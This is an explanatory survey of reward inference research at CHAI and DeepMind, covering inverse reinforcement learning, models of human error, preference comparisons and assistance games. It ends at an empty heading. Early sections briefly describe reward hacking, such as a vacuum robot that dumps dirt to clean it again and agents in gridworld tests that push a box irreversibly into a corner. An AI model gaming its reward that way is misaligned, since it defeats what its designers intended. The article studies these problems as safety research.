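# Reward inference experiments on simulated agents at CHAI and DeepMind, 2016–2019

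## What is reward inference, and why was it tested on simulated agents?

Reward inference uses evidence such as a person's actions, their choice between two results, or their written instructions to work out what they want a machine to do. This branch of machine learning exists because the goals programmers write by hand tend to leave things out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a household example. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. She forgets to say that the robot should not break the vase, so a robot that pursues exactly the goal it was given goes straight over it.

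Alice could add a rule about vases, but then she would need one about scratching the furniture and another about bumping into people. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) judge such lists to be laborious to write and brittle. Alice could also easily forget the vase rule, because the vase is already intact and people seldom think to ask for what they already have.

A written goal can also go wrong because of what it includes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns points each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most points by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

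Between 2016 and 2019, two groups in particular tested remedies on simulated agents. One was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), a notice dated 29 August, reported a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The funder, Open Philanthropy (2016), listed inferring rewards from behavior among the likely topics, and CHAI gives its goal as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". The other group was the safety team at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a DeepMind post of 12 June, presented the first results of a collaboration with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI, then a young research laboratory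 in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) followed a day later and promised more joint work. The paper behind both posts, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), describes its method as a special case of a framework that the Berkeley researchers had published the year before, so the two groups' ideas overlapped from the start.

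### The basic terms

An *agent* is something that acts, such as a robot or a program playing a game, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total of those numbers. The reward function a designer writes down is called a *proxy reward* because it may differ from what the designer wants.

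Where the two differ, the agent can earn a high measured reward through behavior the designer did not want, as the vacuum robot did. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain that it is hard to prevent because a training method has to rule out loopholes without also ruling out creative solutions. An example of such a solution is the famous 37th move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which no human player would have suggested but which turned the game in its favor.

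Many of the early experiments took place in *gridworlds*, which are grids of cells where the agent moves to a neighboring cell at each step. The gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 are at most ten cells by ten. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal cell. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. It can get there fastest by pushing the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck for good. It can also take a slightly longer route by pushing the box to the right, and it could still push the box back from there.

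This board has two scoring rules. The agent trains on the reward function, which covers only the goal and the steps. A *performance function*, which the agent never observes, also takes off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, report that two leading learning programs of the day both made the irreversible push. This did not surprise them, because the programs were not designed to handle the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts the boards to text and scores language models with the same two functions.

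### A model of a person who makes mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from a record of someone's behavior. This inference requires an assumption about how people act on what they want, and the simplest is that they always choose the best available option. That assumption works badly because a reward function that assigns zero to everything makes all actions equally good and so fits any behavior, and many more plausible functions will usually fit as well. It also means that a single mistake by the person permanently rules out the true reward function.

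A *noisily rational* model (the literature also says "Boltzmann-rational") copes with slips. The person picks better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, the chance of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$, the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

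Suppose that walking around the vase is worth 2 to Alice and barging past it is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, she walks around it with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 5$, the probability is about 99.3%. For a given $\beta$, the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 3 instead of 1 would raise it from 73% to 95%. As the gap grows, Alice goes from choosing almost at random to almost always choosing the better option.

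A learner uses this formula with Bayes' rule to infer Alice's values from her choices. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to the values above and the same values swapped, under which she prefers barging past. It then sees her walk around the vase three times and barge past once. (A model of perfect rationality can't explain this, since neither set of values allows her to do both.) At $\beta = 1$, each observation shifts the odds by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Barging past once cancels one of the three detours, leaving odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, that she cares about the vase. At $\beta = 5$, the same four observations give odds of about 22,000 to 1. A learner with too high a $\beta$ will therefore become nearly certain from little evidence. Choices alone also can't determine $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

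Psychologists and economists had long used the same formula. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive it from the fairly weak premise that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best possible. Of all the distributions that fit this premise, the formula gives the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

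The model is still more convenient than accurate. In the formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between the options grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues applied the model to pairs of video clips and allowed for such errors by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

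The options in the formula need not be actions. Jeon and colleagues show that most of the evidence in the field fits the formula once one specifies which options the person could have chosen and what robot behavior each option stands for. Their term for any behavior that fits the formula is *reward-rational choice*. Their account came after most of the experiments, so it organizes the work in hindsight.

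| Evidence | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on display | The path itself |
| Written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behavior it produces in the training environment |
| State of a room | Every state the room could have been in | The past actions that would have led to that state |

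Demonstrations reveal more about what a person wants than comparisons do. In a small gridworld with a rug and a goal, Jeon and colleagues compare two paths that both reach the goal, one of them across the rug. If the person chooses the other path, the robot can infer that they want it to keep off the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration is evidence against every path the person did not take, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot can also infer that the goal is worth reaching. However, nobody observes which options the person was choosing from when they gave the demonstration, and a learner that assumes the wrong options can infer the wrong reward.

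Treating a written reward function as the designer's choice gives a robot less reason to defer to it. The designer chose it because it produced good behavior in the environments at hand, so it is solid evidence of what the designer wants there but weak evidence about anything those environments lacked. Many other reward functions would have produced the same behavior in them. A robot that considers several of these functions can act cautiously where they disagree.

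The state of a room is the least obvious kind of evidence. Jeon and colleagues imagine a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. People who did not mind walking on the carpet would have left marks by now, so the robot can infer that it should stay off without ever having seen anyone avoid it. Shah and colleagues had used this kind of reasoning a year earlier to protect Alice's vase. Their calculation did not quite fit the common formula, so Jeon and colleagues had to alter it, and the two versions are similar but not identical.

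With a shared formula, if pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, a robot can multiply their probabilities to learn from a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch together. It can also work out which question would teach it most. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best to ask for early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. They warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

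### Hiding the true reward

Checking for that kind of failure is difficult with real people, because nobody can observe a person's true reward function and compare it with what the learner inferred. In a simulation, the experimenter can take a task that already has a reward function, such as an Atari game with its score, and hide that function from the learner. A short program with access to the score then stands in for the human. Given two clips of play, it picks whichever earned more points. These judgments are called *synthetic feedback*. At the end, the experimenter uses the hidden score to grade the agent. Shah and colleagues did something similar at Berkeley without the clips. Each of their small worlds had a true reward and an incomplete written one, and they measured how much of the achievable true reward the robot obtained.

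Synthetic feedback is fast and costs almost nothing. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and up to five hours per experiment. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three to five runs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used as many as 6,800 labels per run on nine games, under several training setups. At four seconds a label, a person would need about seven and a half hours to label one run, and most of the runs used synthetic feedback instead. The DeepMind agenda of 2018 also points out that no accident in simulation is unacceptable, since the worst case is a restart.

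In the standard simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that these endings reveal information about the task even when the reward is hidden from the agent. They removed the endings so that human feedback was the agent's only guide to what it should do.

This method can grade reward inference only on tasks that already have a reward function and therefore don't need it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, so they had no score to report and could only publish videos for people to judge.

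Simulating the human is a more serious problem, because a simulated person makes only the errors its author programs, and the one in the 2017 experiments made none. Christiano and colleagues also tested real people, and the gap was modest. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse when both gave the same number of labels, and often about as well as the program did with 40% fewer labels. The researchers suspected that the gap came from labeling errors, disagreements between contractors, and labels that arrived in bunches, none of which the program simulated. People beat the program on one task, a walking robot called Ant, apparently because their instructions told them to favor clips in which the robot stood upright.

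Later researchers tried to make simulated teachers more realistic. *B-Pref* (2021) calls testing with only an ideal teacher unrealistic and adds flaws, such as giving more weight to the end of a clip or flipping an answer at random with a fixed probability. Such tests still include only the flaws that researchers thought of. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compares the answers of people and scripted teachers directly. It reports that older methods had done better with the script than with people on some easy tasks, and warns that tests on scripts "can generate misleading information." *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the opposite result for one method, whose performance dropped sharply when a script replaced the human teachers. Since simulated teachers can make a method look either better or worse than it would with people, lowering every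 simulated result by a set amount would not correct the error.

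## Can a reward be recovered from demonstrations when people make mistakes?

One popular way to infer a reward from demonstrations applies the noisily rational formula to whole paths instead of single choices. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 under the name *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. If $\tau$ is a path and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along it, the person takes that path with probability

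$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the formula describes a person who trades off earning reward against acting as randomly as possible.

The learner starts with an initial reward function. It computes how a noisily rational person would act under that reward and how often they would visit each cell, then compares these counts with the demonstrations. It raises the reward for cells the demonstrator visited more often than predicted, lowers it for cells visited less often, and repeats the process with the updated reward function.

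Suppose Alice can reach the purple door along a corridor or through a narrow gap beside the vase, and she takes the corridor on nine trips out of ten. A learner that starts with a reward of zero for both routes predicts the corridor with probability 0.5. This is 0.4 below the observed 0.9, so the learner adds 0.4 to the corridor's reward and subtracts 0.4 from the gap's. It now predicts the corridor with probability 0.69. The next adjustment, 0.21 each way, raises the prediction to 0.77. The adjustments shrink as the prediction approaches 0.9, where the corridor's reward is about 2.2 higher than the gap's.

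The expensive part is the prediction, because the learner has to solve the whole planning problem again after each adjustment.

### One action, several explanations

The predictions depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both would change none of them. This is harmless, since a robot would choose the same route either way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the problem in 2000 and acknowledged then that many rewards can fit the same behavior. The noisily rational model at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because under that reward Alice would wander at random, and she doesn't.

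Even so, some ambiguity about the reward remains. For example, adding a bonus for entering a cell and subtracting it when the agent leaves doesn't change behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the exact extent of this ambiguity and show that, under the standard models of people, it does no harm while the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward. That guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. Watching the person in several environments can help, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments yield a reward that transfers.

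People's errors create an ambiguity about their reward that observing them in more environments cannot remove. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and different pairs of reward and planner can produce the same ones.

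The formula for noisy rationality provides a small example. If Alice values going around the vase at 2 and barging past at 1, then with $\beta = 1$ she goes around it 73% of the time. She also goes around it 73% of the time if the values are swapped and $\beta = -1$, which means she prefers to barge past but tends to pick the worse option. If the same reversal applies to everything else she wants, the two accounts predict the same behavior in every choice she makes. If the first account is true but a robot infers the second, it will break the vase because it thinks she prefers that.

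There are other explanations of the same detour:

| What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The vase intact | She tends to pick the better option |
| The vase broken | She tends to pick the worse option |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine regardless of what she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She does whatever pays most at that moment |

Any reward is consistent with any behavior if the planner is unrestricted, because the planner could ignore the reward and output that behavior.

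Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goal and the planner. A program that produces Alice's real goal and real biases contains everything needed to compute her behavior. With a few more lines, it can instead produce the explanation that she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, or that she wants to make exactly the movements she makes. These empty explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation is about as short as the true one because it only adds two minus signs.

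The proof assumes a programming language in which these small operations are short, since one could design a language that gave the correct answer a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the empty ones, since it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true explanation were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be nearly as simple.

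A person who always does the opposite of what she wants may sound contrived, so they also give an example from poker. A player has a full house, and only an opponent with the two missing tens can beat her. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he does. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and one of the two beliefs is wrong.

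Her friends could probably tell which it was by watching her play a hand in which she knew her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that her friends already assume a great deal about how people think. They conclude that a learner also needs such *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them. Ordinary IRL already assumes that $\beta$ is positive, which rules out the reversed Alice. The theorem is a bigger obstacle to learning a person's errors from the same data as their goals.

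### Using other tasks

Before studying errors, researchers in Berkeley had tried to learn more from a few demonstrations by sharing information across tasks. A home robot may have many errands, but it should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people on all of them. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to learn what such tasks have in common.

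Xu and colleagues divide each task's demonstrations into two batches. The learner adjusts its reward to the first batch with the maximum-entropy method, then checks how well the adjusted reward explains the second. If the fit is poor, the learner changes the starting point of the adjustment. After many tasks, the learner has a starting point that needs only a small adjustment, based on one or a few demonstrations, to give a good reward for a new task. Xu and colleagues report that this worked from raw images in two domains, with substantially less data than existing methods needed. The method requires the new task to resemble the old ones.

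Gleave and Habryka developed a multi-task version of maximum-entropy IRL in the same year. Neither project tried to identify people's systematic errors, and Xu and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is noisily rational. A shared starting point makes up for missing demonstrations, but if all the demonstrators make the same mistake, the learner will treat it as part of the goal.

### Learning how a person plans

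In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline. Noisy rationality can't explain this properly because it allows for random slips in either direction. It gives no reason to think that the student underestimated the work, as people usually do, rather than overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

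The tests used simulated people in random gridworlds of 14 by 14 cells, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of planner:

- An *optimal* planner made no errors.
- A *naive* planner overvalued rewards close at hand and didn't see this coming, so it would set off for a large reward and stop at a smaller one on the way.
- A *sophisticated* planner had the same weakness but knew it, and took a longer and more dangerous route to stay away from the temptation.
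- A *myopic* planner looked only a few steps ahead.
- An *overconfident* planner underestimated the chance of slipping sideways into a penalty.
- An *underconfident* planner overestimated it.

Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve simulated people in all.

To model people who make mistakes, Shah and colleagues used a neural network that plans approximately. It takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. Training can adjust the network to match the person's actions if the rewards are known, or adjust the reward to match them if the network is fixed.

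"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) got past the impossibility theorem by making assumptions, including that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. It tested two ways to learn the planner, a model of how the person turns rewards into behavior. In the easier setting, the learner saw 7,000 examples of behavior along with the true rewards, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the harder setting, the learner knew none of the person's rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 simulated examples, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 examples of the biased person's behavior.

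For comparison, the same network learned to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational person, and the learner inferred rewards by assuming the demonstrations came from that kind of person. An agent then planned optimally with the inferred reward, and the score is the percentage of the achievable true reward that it earned. The last two columns of the table below show the average published scores for people without noise and with noise.

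| Model of the person | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Learned, no rewards known | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Learning the planner scored 9.8 points higher than the standard assumption of noisy rationality when some rewards were known, and 6.7 points higher when none were. Much of this gain came from not having to know in advance whether the person was noisy. Picking the better of the two fixed assumptions for each group would have done about as well as learning the planner with no known rewards. The gain was clearest for noisy people when some rewards were known, especially for noisy naive and noisy sophisticated planners, where learning the planner scored over 98 and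 assuming noisy rationality scored about 75 to 77.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1, compared with 86.9 for the learner that knew some rewards. They concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. That is true only for people without noise, since the exact planner scored 8.7 on the noisy version of the same optimal person. An exact planner designed for noisy people might have beaten every method in the table, but the comparison did not include one.

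They also removed the step in which the network first imitates an optimal agent. The average score fell to 2.6, or to −3.9 when they alternated between training the planner and the rewards. This is roughly consistent with the theorem, since the method no longer had any way to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

But the version that scored 2.6 was the best at predicting what people would do. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, against 63.6% for the version with the extra step. The exact planner recovered the reward almost perfectly but predicted only 25.7%. A low figure isn't alarming in itself, because several actions are often equally good. The mismatch between predicting actions and recovering the reward is a serious problem for anyone working with real people, because they can check only the predictions.

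The experiments involved no real people, and few households could provide 7,000 examples with known rewards. The method also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also trains on tasks with known rewards, but it learns to infer reward directly from behavior, without a planner.

### Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching

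People may also act differently because they know a robot is watching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a *literal* person, who pursues the goal, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions to teach the robot the goal. Assistance games give people a reason to teach, so a robot might do better if it assumes they will.

They illustrate the risk with a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass and sees someone take the pavement. A literal person who didn't mind the grass would take the pavement half the time, so if the robot started out undecided, it should now think the grass is off limits with probability 2/3. A pedagogic person who didn't mind the grass would have walked on it to show that it was allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that the grass is off limits, even though the evidence supports a probability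 of only 2/3 if the person was just on the way somewhere.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, expecting teaching from a literal person, who isn't teaching, is at least as bad a mistake as reading a teacher literally. If the robot reads people literally, a person who switches to teaching it does at least as well as before, by definition. If the person is literal, reading them literally is the robot's best response, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better and may do worse. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person, which in turn does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching from a literal person.

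One test of this used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, who crossed gridworlds with tiles of three colors. Each color could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. Some participants only tried to score points. Others, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The teachers visited more of the safe colors and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

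As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching from people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than one that took teachers literally. Surprisingly, when people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the one that expected it, though that difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching was a leading one in cognitive science, and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts a robot that expects teaching more than one that doesn't. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference. Milli and Dragan also found, as in the experiment with the biased planners, that a model can predict people better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals.

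### How wrong can the model be?

Mistakes can make a reward easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events, and gave the robot the correct model of each. In small random environments, for every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, the person's behavior at some setting of the bias revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior did.

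In one test, a robot watched a simulated driver merge into traffic and tried to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had. The rewards differed in, for example, how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and seeing this behavior removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Random mistakes can help for a similar reason, because how often someone picks the worse option is evidence of how much worse it is.

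A robot can recover a reward from biased demonstrations only if its model of the person accounts for the bias. When Chan and colleagues modeled the person as noisily rational instead, the results were sometimes worse than if the robot had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. In many cases, modeling the right type of bias was enough, even without its exact strength, and modeling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than modeling none. These simulations tested one bias at a time, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered.

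How close the model has to be is a matter of dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can ruin the inferred reward. Their proof needs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under milder conditions they obtain a bound:

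$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the numbers that define the reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for each action, $\tilde\pi$, are from the person's real ones, $\pi^*$. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the bound on the squared error. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never turn them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues think this condition is natural for many kinds of behavior, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

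Hong and colleagues tested the result on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with demonstrations from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to copy this behavior, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards the copy. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

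Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A learner has to assume the person's *discount rate*, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They prove that if the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to rank behaviors in even roughly the right order. The same is true of a wrong assumption about how actions change the environment.

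This is because the bonuses for entering and leaving a cell cancel out only at the right discount rate. If the person's rate is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, a bonus of 1,000 leaves about 10 points per step uncancelled. Since nothing limits the size of the bonus, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward.

Hong and colleagues had derived bounds for these two errors, a wrong discount rate and wrong beliefs about the environment. Their results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two groups start from different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that only one fits the data, and in their experiments the learner had to find only one number. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, though they accept that narrowing the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their own negative results.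 The risk therefore depends heavily on how much one already knows about the form of the reward. A robot that only has to find the landing pad can tolerate a rough model of its pilot, but a robot that has to learn everything a household cares about can't rely on a rough model of the people in it.

Work from 2026 has relaxed some of the assumptions about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the person's behavior stays the same over time and studies someone still learning the task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It finds that, given enough data, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own mistaken reward.

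Both this work and Skalse and Abate's find that, with plenty of data, assuming the wrong noise level matters little because it only rescales the inferred reward. The 2026 theory does not cover people who never make random mistakes, since it relies on those mistakes to identify the reward.

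## What changes when the person knows the machine is learning from them?

In ordinary IRL, a robot watches a person who acts as if nobody were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in building a helpful machine this way. First, a robot that infers the reward behind someone's morning routine and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by making the robot's goal that the person gets her coffee. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, which leaves no room for her to teach or for the robot to ask questions. Making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and accept a few bad cups, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

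### A game with one secret

Their alternative is the *assistance game*, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. It has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. Their reward function is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Before play starts, chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees the result. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both try to maximize

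$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Nothing in the rules tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. They do so when it pays, because they share the reward.

Planning for two players who each know something the other doesn't is usually infeasible beyond tiny problems, since each has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only hidden information is $\theta$, which the human knows and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every case, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human knows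 which case applies and follows the rule. The coordinator then updates the probability of each $\theta$ based on her action and plans the next step.

Those probabilities are also the robot's belief about the reward, so the robot can play optimally using only its belief and the current state. The single planner's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which general methods already existed.

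But the result depends on the coordinator, which is fictional. Optimal play assumes that both players settled on their policies before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program a person like this, and they left for later work the question of how a human and a robot would come to understand each other.

### Two staples or one of each

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a small example about office supplies to prove that teaching can beat an expert demonstration. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and at the start every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human moves first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. Since the robot has no more chances to learn, it does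 best by acting as if $\theta$ were the average of its belief.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. A robot that expects this kind of demonstration learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each.

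| She makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 of her own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

The same calculation gives the full range of preferences for which making one of each is her best choice. One of each leads to a total of $1 + 50 = 51$ whatever $\theta$ is. Two staples, followed by 90 more, are worth $92(1 - \theta)$, which is less than 51 when $\theta$ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. Two paperclips, followed by 90 more, are worth $92\theta$, which is less than 51 when $\theta$ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values she makes one of each. A robot that knows this takes one of each to mean that $\theta$ is between them. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player can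 do better by changing policy alone.

Averaged over everything she might want, the gain is small. The expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because only 11% of the possible values of $\theta$ fall in the interval. But an expert demonstration is still not her best reply to a robot that expects one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption that they give expert demonstrations.

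### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Another experiment used a navigation task on a grid. The reward of each cell was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and weaker further away. The robot knew where the points were but not the weights. For the first half of the game, the human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random cell and acted alone, using the reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy IRL.

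One simulated human gave expert demonstrations, which earned as much reward as possible along the way. The other gave instructive ones, choosing the path $\tau$ that maximized

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

$\phi(\tau)$ is how much of each feature the path passes through, so the first term is the reward the path earns. The second term is a penalty for straying from $\phi_\theta$, the feature amounts the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to make herself understood. In the illustrated example, the expert walked straight to the best spot and stayed there, and the robot learned little except where that spot was. The instructive path went to both areas of high reward.

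The experiment used 500 sampled sets of weights and measured the robot's *regret*, which is the reward it lost by not knowing the true weights. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret with both 3 and 10 features, and to a more accurate inferred reward.

The experiment then varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest when it expected moderate rationality. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from watching the human. One that expects perfection is also hard to teach, because many different rewards have the same best path and the human can't show which one is hers. She can convey more to a robot that expects her behavior to be moderately noisy.

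The "human" in this experiment was an algorithm that was given its exact reward and chose its paths based on how the robot would learn from them. The experiment therefore shows how much a standard IRL robot could gain from well-chosen demonstrations, but it doesn't show that people would choose them. The teachers in Milli and Dragan's study did choose such demonstrations, but the robot designed to assume it was being taught did not perform better as a result.

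### Signals in the kitchen

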